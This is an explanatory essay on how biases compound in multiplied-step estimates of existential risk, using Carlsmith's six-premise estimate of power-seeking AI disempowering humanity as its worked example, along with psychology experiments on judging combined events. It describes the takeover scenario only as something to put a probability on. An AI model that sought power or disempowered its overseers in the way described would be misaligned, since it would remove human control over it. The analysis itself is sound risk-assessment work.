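# How cognitive biases compound in chained estimates of existential risk, and which biases matter most

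## What a chained risk estimate is and where bias can enter

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future potential. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on these dangers often want a probability for each, because money and attention are limited and a one-in-ten danger calls for a different response from a one-in-a-million danger. Many published estimates come from splitting a catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. This method is simple and easy to check, but errors of judgement can enter at several points, and multiplication can turn a few modest errors into a large one.

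### Why researchers estimate in steps

Most risks can be estimated by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance of a house fire from how many houses burned last year. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to record it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed the published estimates and found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data or a model. Every source on AI did so. A later review of AI dangers, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), still found no standard method for calculating the risk.

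Data on smaller disasters are a weak basis for estimating extinction risk. The blogger titotal shows why in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), using a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and the data follow a regular curve. Extending that curve until the death toll equals the world's population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover death tolls across about three orders of magnitude and the curve has to hold for another seven. A very slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

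Breaking a catastrophe into steps helps when there is no record of the catastrophe itself, because some of the events leading to it have precedents. Several researchers have estimated the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic by combining the probabilities of two more likely events, a laboratory infection and a biosecurity failure. Another estimate, which Beard and colleagues also describe, treats nuclear war as the end of a sequence of four events that begins with something like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

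The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where the vertical bar reads "given". A third event adds a factor P(C | A and B), and so on. An estimate of this form is a chain, and each step with its conditional probability is a link. A common complaint is that the steps of a catastrophe are not independent of one another. They usually aren't, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the rule needs no assumption of independence. The conditional probabilities already carry the dependence, provided that the person who supplies them really does suppose the earlier steps to have happened. That is a demanding proviso.

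A clear method does not guarantee agreement. According to Beard and colleagues, two sets of authors worked through the same influenza chain and reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chained estimate of risk from AI. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems with faulty objectives take power from humanity and keep it. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

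| Link | Claim, given all the links above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
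| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. The timelines figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. The report does not argue for it, and he invites readers to substitute their own. His 80% for incentives allows for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will handle most tasks. The report discusses alignment difficulty at the greatest length. Developers select systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, which makes problems likely. But testing should expose many bad systems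 before release, and companies have their own reasons not to deploy systems they can't trust.

He expects warning signs before high-impact failures, so the link requires that people respond to them badly. He thinks this is more likely than not, because many developers will be competing and the less careful ones will pressure the others to keep up. He is less sure about disempowerment, since a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the loss of the whole world. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95% he gives the last link. When these estimates are multiplied, a figure backed by one sentence counts as much as a figure backed by pages of argument.

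The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six figures in the report unchanged. In November 2025, in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, a post about his move to the AI company Anthropic, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That claim is broader, with no 2070 deadline and no list of premises. The old chain is still more useful to study because anyone can recompute it and because other people, including superforecasters (people chosen for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments), have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises.

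### Bias, noise and a scale for both

Bias is error that leans the same way on average, such as a bathroom scale reading two kilos heavy every morning. Noise is error that varies randomly around zero. For example, Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

Beard and colleagues point out that averaging many people's independent judgments tends to cancel random errors but doesn't remove a bias they share. Such biases are common, and contact between people can strengthen them. Similarly, an error that affects several links in one person's chain does not cancel when the links are multiplied.

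The usual test for bias in probabilities is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which can never exist for human extinction, so evidence about bias in extinction estimates has to come from forecasts on other questions.

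Bias is easier to measure in log-odds than in percentage points, because adding ten points to a probability of 95% would give an impossible 105%. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes about −0.41 and 95% becomes about 2.94. If we add 0.5 to the log-odds and convert back, 40% rises to 52% and 95% rises to 97%. No shift in log-odds, however large, takes a probability past 0 or 1, so we can apply the same shift to every link of a chain and still get valid probabilities.

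### Where the biases enter

The AI theorist Yudkowsky compiled an early catalogue of these biases in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), drawing on decades of experiments on mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they cause. The main entries are availability, hindsight bias, the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the affect heuristic, scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy. Scope neglect (the failure of concern to grow with the size of a harm) and bystander apathy (the tendency to do less when others are present) matter less here because they affect what people do about a risk more than how probable they think it is.

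titotal's list is more recent and starts from a different puzzle, the enormous spread between published estimates. Its eight reasons are made-up numbers, uninformative data, the lack of natural bounds on a small probability, anchoring, "humility bias", multi-step reasoning, a group of other biases, and groupthink. The two writers lean in different directions. Yudkowsky mostly wants to explain why people take extinction too lightly, whereas titotal doubts that the estimates carry useful information and has an eye for the ways they come out too high. Neither list settles the direction of the overall error. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiments had yet addressed existential risk in particular, and titotal offers the eight reasons as guesses.

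For a chain, it helps to sort the biases by where they enter, since this determines how much of the calculation they can reach.

Some biases act inside a single link. Anchoring pulls an estimate toward a number the person has just seen. In a classic experiment that Yudkowsky retells, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guesses were 25 and 45, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant. Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People in one study wrongly thought homicide was a more common cause of death than diabetes, and a follow-up found that such errors correlated closely with newspaper coverage. Availability should push estimates of AI risk down because no one remembers an extinction, but it could also push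 them up because many people remember films about murderous machines.

Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than one's knowledge warrants. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had answered a question correctly were right 73% of the time. titotal's humility bias is the opposite mistake, refusing to give a probability near 0 because one knows little about the subject. An imaginary friend called Ed puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5%, when the best scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000. This invented example is evidence only that the mistake is possible, but it illustrates why "be less confident" is unsafe advice for rare events.

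Other biases affect every link. General optimism or pessimism is a tendency to expect good or bad outcomes whatever the question. One source is the affect heuristic, which means judging a thing's risks by an overall good or bad feeling about it. Yudkowsky admits to what looks like a case of this. He once expected the largest benefits of all from AI and felt no anxiety about it until he worked through the problems in detail. Normalcy bias, the expectation that the future will resemble the present, would also lower the estimates for most links in a chain like Carlsmith's. Confirmation bias, the search for evidence that supports what one already believes, can push estimates up or down, and someone who starts with a total in mind may show it on all six questions.

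Bias can also enter through group deference, when people adopt others' figures instead of using their own judgement. titotal imagines a respected thinker who gives an offhand estimate of 5% for some new danger. A few colleagues read the report and settle near 5%, the wider community follows them, and soon the figure looks like a consensus although only one person made an estimate. Carlsmith sees a related hazard in his own position, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

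A third group of errors lies in the structure of the chain, so better estimates for the existing steps will not fix them. One such error is a missing route, a way to catastrophe that the steps leave out. The full probability of disaster is the probability along the specified path plus the probability by any other path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives gradual, permanent disempowerment without any one great catastrophe as a possible example of another path. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound for this reason. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls the adjustment unprincipled.

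Wrong conditioning means judging a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, an estimate for the disempowerment link should assume that developers have already deployed dangerous systems and that those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who instead pictures today's institutions facing a first scare will probably give too low a number. The number could also be too high, since a world that has suffered that much damage may be thoroughly alarmed. Carlsmith lists this problem among his own doubts about chains.

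Finally, bias can enter through the choice of which existing estimates get attention. Selection bias is the error that arises when the estimates people see are not a fair sample of those that exist. Beard and colleagues found that specialists often go on citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. Their examples include a widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions that is higher than most others and that volcanologists often regard as pessimistic. An estimate's fame can also give it too much influence. The philosopher Toby Ord published a table of personal estimates, with many warnings, in his book *The Precipice*, and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the worry that readers could anchor on it too strongly. These biases matter outside research too, because the AI safety community relies heavily on such forecasts to guide decisions,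 according to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Judging whether Carlsmith's 5% should have been 0.5% or 30% takes more than a list of possible biases. It requires knowing how errors combine, including whether slight pessimism across six links distorts the estimate more than a bad anchor on one, and when errors cancel. It also requires knowing which errors are largest in practice among the people who make these estimates.

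## What the arithmetic says about small errors in a chain

Suppose the right figure for every link in a six-link chain is 60%, and someone estimates 50% for each. Each error looks small, but the estimates multiply to 1.6% instead of 4.7%, about a third of the correct answer. The error in the final answer grows with the number of links, though it also depends on how high the probabilities are and whether the individual errors tend to go in the same direction.

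### Why bias outruns noise

Logarithms show where the factor of three comes from, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If P is the result of the chain and p₁ to pₙ are its links, then

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

An error that multiplies one link by some factor shifts that link's logarithm by a fixed amount, and these shifts add up along the chain. Writing 50% instead of 60% divides a link by 1.2, which lowers its logarithm by 0.18. Six such errors lower the logarithm of the final probability P by 1.09, which divides P by about three. In general, if the logarithm of every link is off by b, then ln P is off by n × b, where n is the number of links.

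Noise accumulates more slowly than bias because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The standard deviation measures the typical size of a random error, and its square is the variance. When errors are independent, their variances add, so n links, each with standard deviation s, have a total variance of n × s². The typical error in ln P is the square root of that, √n × s.

| Number of links | Result too low by, if every link is too low by a factor of 1.2 | Typical error either way, if each link has independent noise of a factor of 1.2 |
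|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 79 | 2.4 |

Over six links, a consistent bias only two-fifths the size of the noise on each link adds as much error to the final estimate as the noise does. A small consistent bias therefore deserves more worry than its size on any one link suggests.

People often say that random errors wash out. They do in an average, but in a product they keep growing, just slowly. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error of an estimate built from parts, in terms of the judgements that go into it. The way the parts combine makes a large difference. One common method splits a question by some related event B:

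P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

The probability of an event A can be calculated as a weighted average of its probability if B happens and its probability if B doesn't. If B is known to have a 50% chance, and the two conditional probabilities have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in the result is 71% as large as the error in either one. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students used this method to answer 32 general-knowledge questions. The calculated probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than direct estimates, partly because combining the estimates reduced random errors. A chain has no averaging step, so this finding doesn't automatically apply to it.

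### Which links pass a bias on

A bias that multiplies every link by the same factor is easy to calculate with but could push a 95% link past 100%, so it is better to treat the bias as a shift in log-odds. If L is the log-odds of a link, its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), and so

ln p = −ln(1 + e⁻ᴸ)

The slope of this curve is 1 − p, so a small shift d in a link's log-odds L changes ln p by about (1 − p) × d. The change in ln p is about nine-tenths of the shift for a link with a probability of 10%, half for one at 50%, and a twentieth for one at 95%.

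Here is what happens to Carlsmith's six links when the same shift of half a unit applies to all of them.

| Link | Probability | Weight (1 − p) | Shifted by −0.5 | Shifted by +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 0.35 | 53% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.20 | 71% | 87% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.60 | 29% | 52% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 0.35 | 53% | 75% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.60 | 29% | 52% |
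| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 | 92% | 97% |
| **Whole chain** | **5.1%** | **2.15 (sum)** | **1.5%** | **13%** |

Each change in the table is modest. Two careful people could easily differ by ten points on whether the world will respond well to dangerous AI systems. Yet the highest total is nearly nine times the lowest. The right answer is 1.5% if Carlsmith's figures are all half a unit too high, and 13% if they are all half a unit too low.

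The weights predict the size of the change fairly well. They sum to 2.15, so a shift of 0.5 should move ln P by about 1.07, which changes P by a factor of 2.9 in either direction. The exact factors are 3.4 downwards and 2.6 upwards. They differ from the estimate because it holds the weights fixed, whereas a link becomes more sensitive as it falls and less sensitive as it rises.

The two 40% links account for more than half of the total weight and the last link for about 2% of it. This is some comfort, because the last link is the one Carlsmith had thought about least. If his 95% should really have been 80%, the total would fall only from 5.1% to 4.3%. (The weights say how much of a given shift gets through. Ranking biases by their share of the final spread also requires knowing how large each shift is.)

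Slight pessimism on every link can also raise the total more than any error on a single link. If a bad anchor pushed alignment difficulty from 40% to certainty, the total would rise to 12.8%, slightly less than the 13% that results from raising all six links by half a unit. A single link has more influence in the downward direction, because it can fall to zero and make the whole product zero. To lower the total to 1.5% by itself, the alignment link would have to drop to 12%. That shift of 1.6 units is more than three times the size of the shared one, but an anchor or a misunderstanding could cause it.

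Because of these weights, the earlier result that bias grows in proportion to n depends on each added link being a new requirement of similar probability. Splitting the same event into finer steps does not increase bias in that proportion, because each step must then be closer to certain and so passes on less bias.

A shift of half a unit would move a direct estimate of 5.1%, made without steps, to 3.2% or 8.2%, depending on the direction. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 5%. The same shift moves that version to 1.7% or 10%. If someone split the original 5.1% into thousands of equal steps, the shift would move it to about 0.7% or 17%, which is the limit however many steps are added. Most of the added sensitivity to bias therefore comes from the first few splits. This limit holds only if people are willing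 to write 99.9% when a step is nearly certain, and it disappears if they never go above 90%.

### When errors go together

So far the errors have been either identical across links or completely independent. Real errors are probably somewhere in between. The correlation between two errors, written r, measures how closely they are related. If r is 0, knowing one error doesn't help us predict the other, and if r is 1, the two always rise and fall together.

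Give the logarithm of each link an error with the same standard deviation s, and give every pair of errors the same correlation r. The variance of a sum contains one term of size s² for each link, plus one of size r × s² for each link paired with each other link. There are n of the first kind and n × (n − 1) of the second, so

Variance of ln P = n × s² × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With six links, the variance has six terms for individual links and thirty for pairs of links, so a small correlation has a large effect. At r = 0.2, the pair terms add as much variance as the individual terms, doubling the total.

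If s = 0.5, each link is typically off by a factor of about 1.65. If the errors in ln P are normally distributed, 90% of them will fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.

| Correlation between link errors | 90% range for the result, as a factor either way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 43 |
| 1 | 139 |

Each error can be split into a part shared by all the links and a part specific to its link. The link-specific parts mostly offset one another, so their total grows with the square root of n. The shared part is the same for every link, so its total grows with n, and within one person's estimate it acts as a bias of unknown direction. At r = 0.5, the shared part accounts for 86% of the variance in a six-link chain.

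*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to splitting up forecasting questions, therefore warns that multiplying estimates together is especially sensitive to correlated errors in those estimates. A forecaster would make such errors if they were generally pessimistic, or if they read about one alarming incident before answering all six questions.

The formula doesn't cap probabilities at 100%, so its factor of 43 isn't a usable error bar for Carlsmith's 5.1%. Multiplying 5.1% by 43 gives over 200%, and even one standard deviation would take a 95% link to 157%. If we put the spread of 0.5 on the log-odds instead and apply the weights from the earlier table, the approximate 90% range for his chain shrinks to a factor of 2.3 either way at r = 0 and 4.0 at r = 0.5, so correlation still widens the range considerably.

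In a rough check of his own, Carlsmith put in low-end estimates for all the premises, then high-end ones, and the total varied between about 1% and about 40%. Drawing each input at random from a range narrowed this, but, as he notes, that "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". The two methods correspond to opposite ends of the table. Setting every premise low or high together assumes the errors move together, while separate random draws assume they are independent and so can offset one another. Independence is the hardest assumption to defend when all six answers come from the same person.

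### Shared uncertainty raises the average

Correlation widens the range and can also change the central estimate. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Each of six links has a probability of 70% in the dangerous world and 30% in the safe one. They therefore give each link the average, 50%, and the chain comes to 1.6%.

But six links of 70% multiply to 11.8% in the dangerous world, and six of 30% multiply to 0.07% in the safe one. The probability of catastrophe is the average of these products, 5.9%, almost four times the chain's estimate. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because it mixes the two worlds, as if the first step could happen in the dangerous world and the second in the safe one.

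Conditioning each step on the earlier ones removes the mistake. If the first step has happened, the dangerous world is more likely, so the second step should get 58% rather than 50%. After two steps, the third should get 64%, and the last three should get about 67%, 69% and 69%. With the first step still at 50%, the six probabilities multiply to 5.9%. The person who wrote 50% six times didn't update on the earlier steps happening, which is the conditioning error Carlsmith worries about in his own method.

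Nuclear engineers met the same problem decades ago. To estimate how often a plant's core would suffer damage, they multiply the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts. In 1981 Apostolakis and Kaplan described an error in how this was usually done, involving an effect engineers now call the state-of-knowledge correlation. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains it in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty with the example of two parallel valves in a system that fails only if both fail to open.

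Engineers rarely have a separate record for each valve. They estimate both failure probabilities from the same pool of data on similar valves, so if that estimate is too low, it is too low for both. Call the uncertain failure probability X. The chance that both valves fail is X², and its average, written E, is

E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

Squaring the average failure probability gives only the first term. The second term comes from uncertainty about X and grows with it. In Apostolakis and Kaplan's figures, the average valve fails 1.5 times in a thousand. Squaring this gives about 2.3 failures of the pair in a million, but the true average is 6 in a million. Treating the two estimates as independent makes the mean 2.7 times too small and the variance about 51 times too small.

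This example does not require one valve to affect the other. If a flood disabled both, engineers would call it a common-cause failure and model it separately, and the NRC warns that accounting for one kind of correlation does not account for the other. The first valve's failure is evidence that valves of this type are worse than the engineers thought, so the right conditional probability for the second valve is 4 in a thousand. Someone who asks only whether the first failure would cause the second will answer no and leave the probability at 1.5 in a thousand. Similarly, supposing that AI developers have deployed dangerous systems means asking both what those systems would do next and what their deployment would imply about how competent the world is.

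Jensen's inequality explains this more generally. For a curve that bends upwards, such as X², the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input. Deng (2018) uses the inequality to explain why nuclear analysts often find that multiplying average inputs gives roughly the same mean as random sampling, as long as the sampling leaves out the state-of-knowledge correlation.

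EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the American electricity industry's research institute, found that the effect generally added less than 10% to the core damage frequency in several sample plant models. The increase was small because a plant's total risk is the sum of a great many combinations of failures, most of which don't involve two parts estimated from the same data. That reason doesn't apply to a chain. EPRI also lists exceptions where the effect can be significant, such as valves that rupture at the same time.

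EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk the affected combinations can make up before the effect exceeds 10%. When two parts share an estimate whose high end is three times its middle value, the limit is about 18% of the total. When the high end is ten times the middle value, the limit is about 2%. When three parts share an estimate, the limit is about 3% even if the high end is only three times the middle value. A chain like Carlsmith's is a single combination of six parts, all judged by the same person. Its links are far less uncertain in relative terms than the rate of a rare valve failure, since a 40% link can rise at most two and a half times, but the one combination makes up the whole total, so the effect isn't diluted.

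In the running example, suppose each of Carlsmith's six figures is equally likely to be half a unit of log-odds too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the average product is 5.0%, practically unchanged. If the errors are shared, so that all six figures are too high or all six too low, the average is 7.3%, halfway between the 1.5% and 13% in the table, even though each figure is exactly as uncertain as before. With errors of a full unit, which turn 40% into either 20% or 64%, the average is 4.8% if they are independent and 13% if they are shared.

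Carlsmith should not necessarily have reported 7% or 13%. If he updated fully on the earlier premises at every step, his figures already include the correction and 5.1% can stand as his average. If he updated only partly, 5.1% is lower than his own beliefs imply. Ignoring positively correlated uncertainty makes the product too small, so the direction of the error follows from the arithmetic here, which is unusual.

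Correlations can also be negative. For instance, if AI systems turned out harder to align than anyone expected, their failures might be so obvious that developers stopped in time, so a higher probability than expected for one link would go with a lower one for another. In the example with 30% and 70%, the most extreme negative correlation occurs when exactly three links are high and three are low, but nobody knows which. The average product is then 0.9%. With the same uncertainty about every link, the answer can therefore be anything from 0.9% to 5.9%, depending on how the errors are correlated, and is 1.6% if they are independent.

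Reporting the whole interval is one honest response when no one can defend a particular correlation. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) develops a general method for finding that interval. The method holds fixed what is known about each input, then finds the lowest and highest results possible under any dependence consistent with those facts. Iskandar applied it to a model of how many imported animals to test for disease before letting a herd pass, using eleven sets of assumptions about dependence. Analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. The model is only an illustration, but Iskandar's complaint that the assumption of independence "rarely receives scrutiny" applies well beyond animal inspection.

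Ignoring correlation can also lead analysts to discard a risk before anyone has studied it. Plant models contain so many combinations of failures that analysts drop those below some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. The NRC points out that a combination can fall below the cut-off just because someone treated its parts as independent, and it is then left out of every later calculation. Someone who multiplies six cautious guesses, gets a tiny number and stops thinking about the danger could be making the same mistake.

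These formulas are not based on observations of people. The half-unit shift was convenient for calculation, but real biases could be a tenth as large or several times larger, and they could lean either way. A reader who thinks AI researchers are too pessimistic can use the table to turn 5.1% into 1.5%, while one who thinks they are complacent can turn it into 13%, and both calculations would be correct. Deciding between them takes evidence about how people judge probabilities.

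## Experiments on judging combined events and on splitting questions

Psychologists have fairly clear evidence that people usually overestimate the probability of a combination of events when they judge it by feel, without multiplying. Psychologists are much less sure whether splitting a question into parts makes the answer more accurate, and the trials most similar to chained risk estimates are small and recent.

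### Judging a combination by feel

A conjunction is the event that several things all happen, and a disjunction is the event that at least one of them does. The catastrophe at the end of a chain is a conjunction of all the links. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested how people judge both kinds by having them choose between gambles rather than state probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe some of these gambles in their 1974 review of research on judgement. Drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red has a 50% chance. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, has a 48% chance, yet most people preferred that bet. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They judged the combined probability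 to be too close to the probability of the parts, so they overestimated conjunctions and underestimated disjunctions.

The gambles show the direction of the error but give little idea of its size. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured the size by showing volunteers sets of three spinners, like those in a board game, and asking for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The average answers for sets of three equal spinners are below, next to results he quotes from two earlier studies. Cohen and colleagues (1971) obtained the 30% and the 11%, and Bar-Hillel the 15%.

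| Chance of each of three events | Correct chance of all three | Fischhoff's volunteers | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% | 30% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% | 11%, 15% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% | |

The average answers are nearly three times too high in the top row and about forty times too high in the bottom one, but people differed widely. A conjunction can never be more likely than its least likely part. About 45% of the volunteers followed this rule on at least ten of twelve sets, while 27% broke it on at least ten. For three spinners at 12.5%, the first group averaged 2% and the second 17%. Even the first group's average was about ten times too high. Nearly everyone judged single spinners accurately.

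Fischhoff also reframed the spinner problem as a short chain of risks, in which a landfill leaks chemicals, the chemicals reach someone, and that person falls ill. Again, about half the volunteers followed the rule and about a quarter consistently broke it. It made no difference whether the person at risk was a stranger or the volunteer. In another version, people made up their own events, such as an election result and a spell of bad weather, and 42% of the answers still rated the combination as more likely than its least likely part.

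The error with disjunctions was just as clear. Volunteers who considered twelve single spinners together expected about four to stop in the black, roughly the sum of their separate estimates. But they put the chance that at least one would do so at 67%, when those estimates implied 99.6%.

Unlike spins of a spinner, the steps to a catastrophe are not independent or repeatable. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) tested both repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between the parts. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all of the strategies led to overestimates.

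In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked 39 people about real possibilities, a task closer to forecasting. Participants estimated the chance that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon in the next decade, that terrorist activity would fall substantially, and that both would happen. The average answers were 39%, 27% and 26%, although a nuclear attack would make a fall in terrorist activity much less likely. Over sixteen such sets, the answers broke the rules of probability on 56% of trials. These violations include conjunction errors but also others, such as giving two events 70% and 75% but both together 40%, which implies a −5% chance that neither happens.

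Numbers picked at random would fail this strict test 67% of the time, so 56% is a poor result. But the answers were far from random. People agreed to some extent about which events were more likely, and they tended to place the combination between its two parts. For example, they gave the United States a 15% chance of opening its borders to everyone, a 46% chance of making English its official language, and a 26% chance of doing both. They roughly multiplied the two probabilities on 28% of trials. They broke the rules less often when they estimated the parts first (51%) than when they judged the combination first (62%).

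People still overestimate the chance of combined events after learning more about the parts. In Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, 29 students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched marbles come out of coloured boxes and then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from each of two boxes. After a second round of watching, they ranked the combinations better, and the correlation between their estimates and the correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But they still overestimated the chance of the combinations by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 18 before.

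A memory aid helped more in a second experiment with 41 students, where half could see their own estimates for the separate boxes while they judged the combinations. They overestimated by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 for the students who had to remember their estimates. By the last round, eight of the 20 students with the aid made almost no conjunction errors, but six made them on more than nine trials in ten.

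Writing down a probability for each link and combining them with a calculator avoids this error at the final step, which is an advantage of chains. The error can still occur if someone estimates the total by feel, or if a single link contains an unstated conjunction or disjunction. Carlsmith's fourth link contains both. It requires that systems seek power *and* do a trillion dollars of damage, and people may overestimate the chance of that combination. But only *some* of a great many systems need to do this, over a period of decades, and people may underestimate the chance that any will.

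### Three explanations and what they imply for a chain

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Their most famous example is Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. More than 85% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". In their view, participants did this because the longer description sounds more like Linda.

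Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, collect the evidence against representativeness as the explanation. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 1991 that people made the error just as often about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, of whom they had no mental picture. People also made it just as often when one half of the statement was about Linda and the other half about someone else, so the whole statement could not match a description of any one person. Representativeness may contribute in particular cases, but the error clearly occurs without it.

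Another explanation is that people average the parts when they should multiply them. In the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested, the judged probability of two events is

β × (the lower probability) + (1 − β) × (the higher probability)

where β is a weight between 0.5 and 1, and they set it at 0.8. This rule gets the ranking of combinations about right while making nearly all of them too likely, which is the pattern they saw. It predicted the answers of 18 of the 21 students without a memory aid better than multiplication did.

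Costello and Watts think people reason correctly but with a noisy memory. To judge how likely something is, a person calls up a sample of past episodes and counts how many contain it. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading an episode, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If the true probability is P, the average answer is

(1 − P) × d + P × (1 − d) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

If d, the chance of a misreading, is 5%, people give an average answer of 9.5% for an event with a true probability of 5%, and 90.5% for one at 95%. Random misreadings produce this bias because an estimate near 0% or 100% has more room to err toward the middle. They can also lead people to judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. To explain cases like Linda, where this happens more than half the time, Costello and Watts add the assumption that people misread combinations more often than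 single events.

Their simulation of an earlier experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon matched the error rates well, with a correlation of 0.95. The averaging rule implies an error rate of at least 50% for almost any pair, but some pairs in that experiment had rates around 10% or less. Nilsson and colleagues found evidence against the noise explanation. If noise caused the errors, people with more erratic answers should make more of them, but the correlation was about zero. The six students who made errors on more than 90% of trials were remarkably consistent from one round to the next. It seems likely that some people multiply, others average, and everyone's answers are a bit noisy.

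Explanations that make the same predictions about marbles can make different predictions about a chain of estimates. Suppose Carlsmith's six figures were exactly right, so that the correct total is 5.1%. The noise figures below use the misreading rates that Costello and Watts fitted to one set of experiments, which were 5% generally and 9% for combinations.

| Explanation | Judging the whole chain by feel | Judging six links and multiplying |
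|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Too high if the story is convincing | Too high for any link that suits the story |
| Averaging | 40% or more | 5.1% |
| Correct reasoning plus noise | 9.6%, or 13% with extra noise for combinations | 4.7% |

All three make the judgement of the whole chain too high. Someone who averages the links' probabilities can never go below that of the least likely link, which is 40% here. When people judge each link separately and multiply, the averaging error disappears. The noise error nearly disappears too, because Carlsmith's links lie on both sides of 50%.

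It would not cancel in every chain. Noise pulls each link toward 50%, so six links that should be 90% each become 86%, and the total drops from 53% to 40%. Six links that should be 10% each become 14%, and the total comes out more than seven times too high. (These sums treat a link as a single event, which is generous for something as complicated as permanent disempowerment.)

### Missing branches and unpacked events

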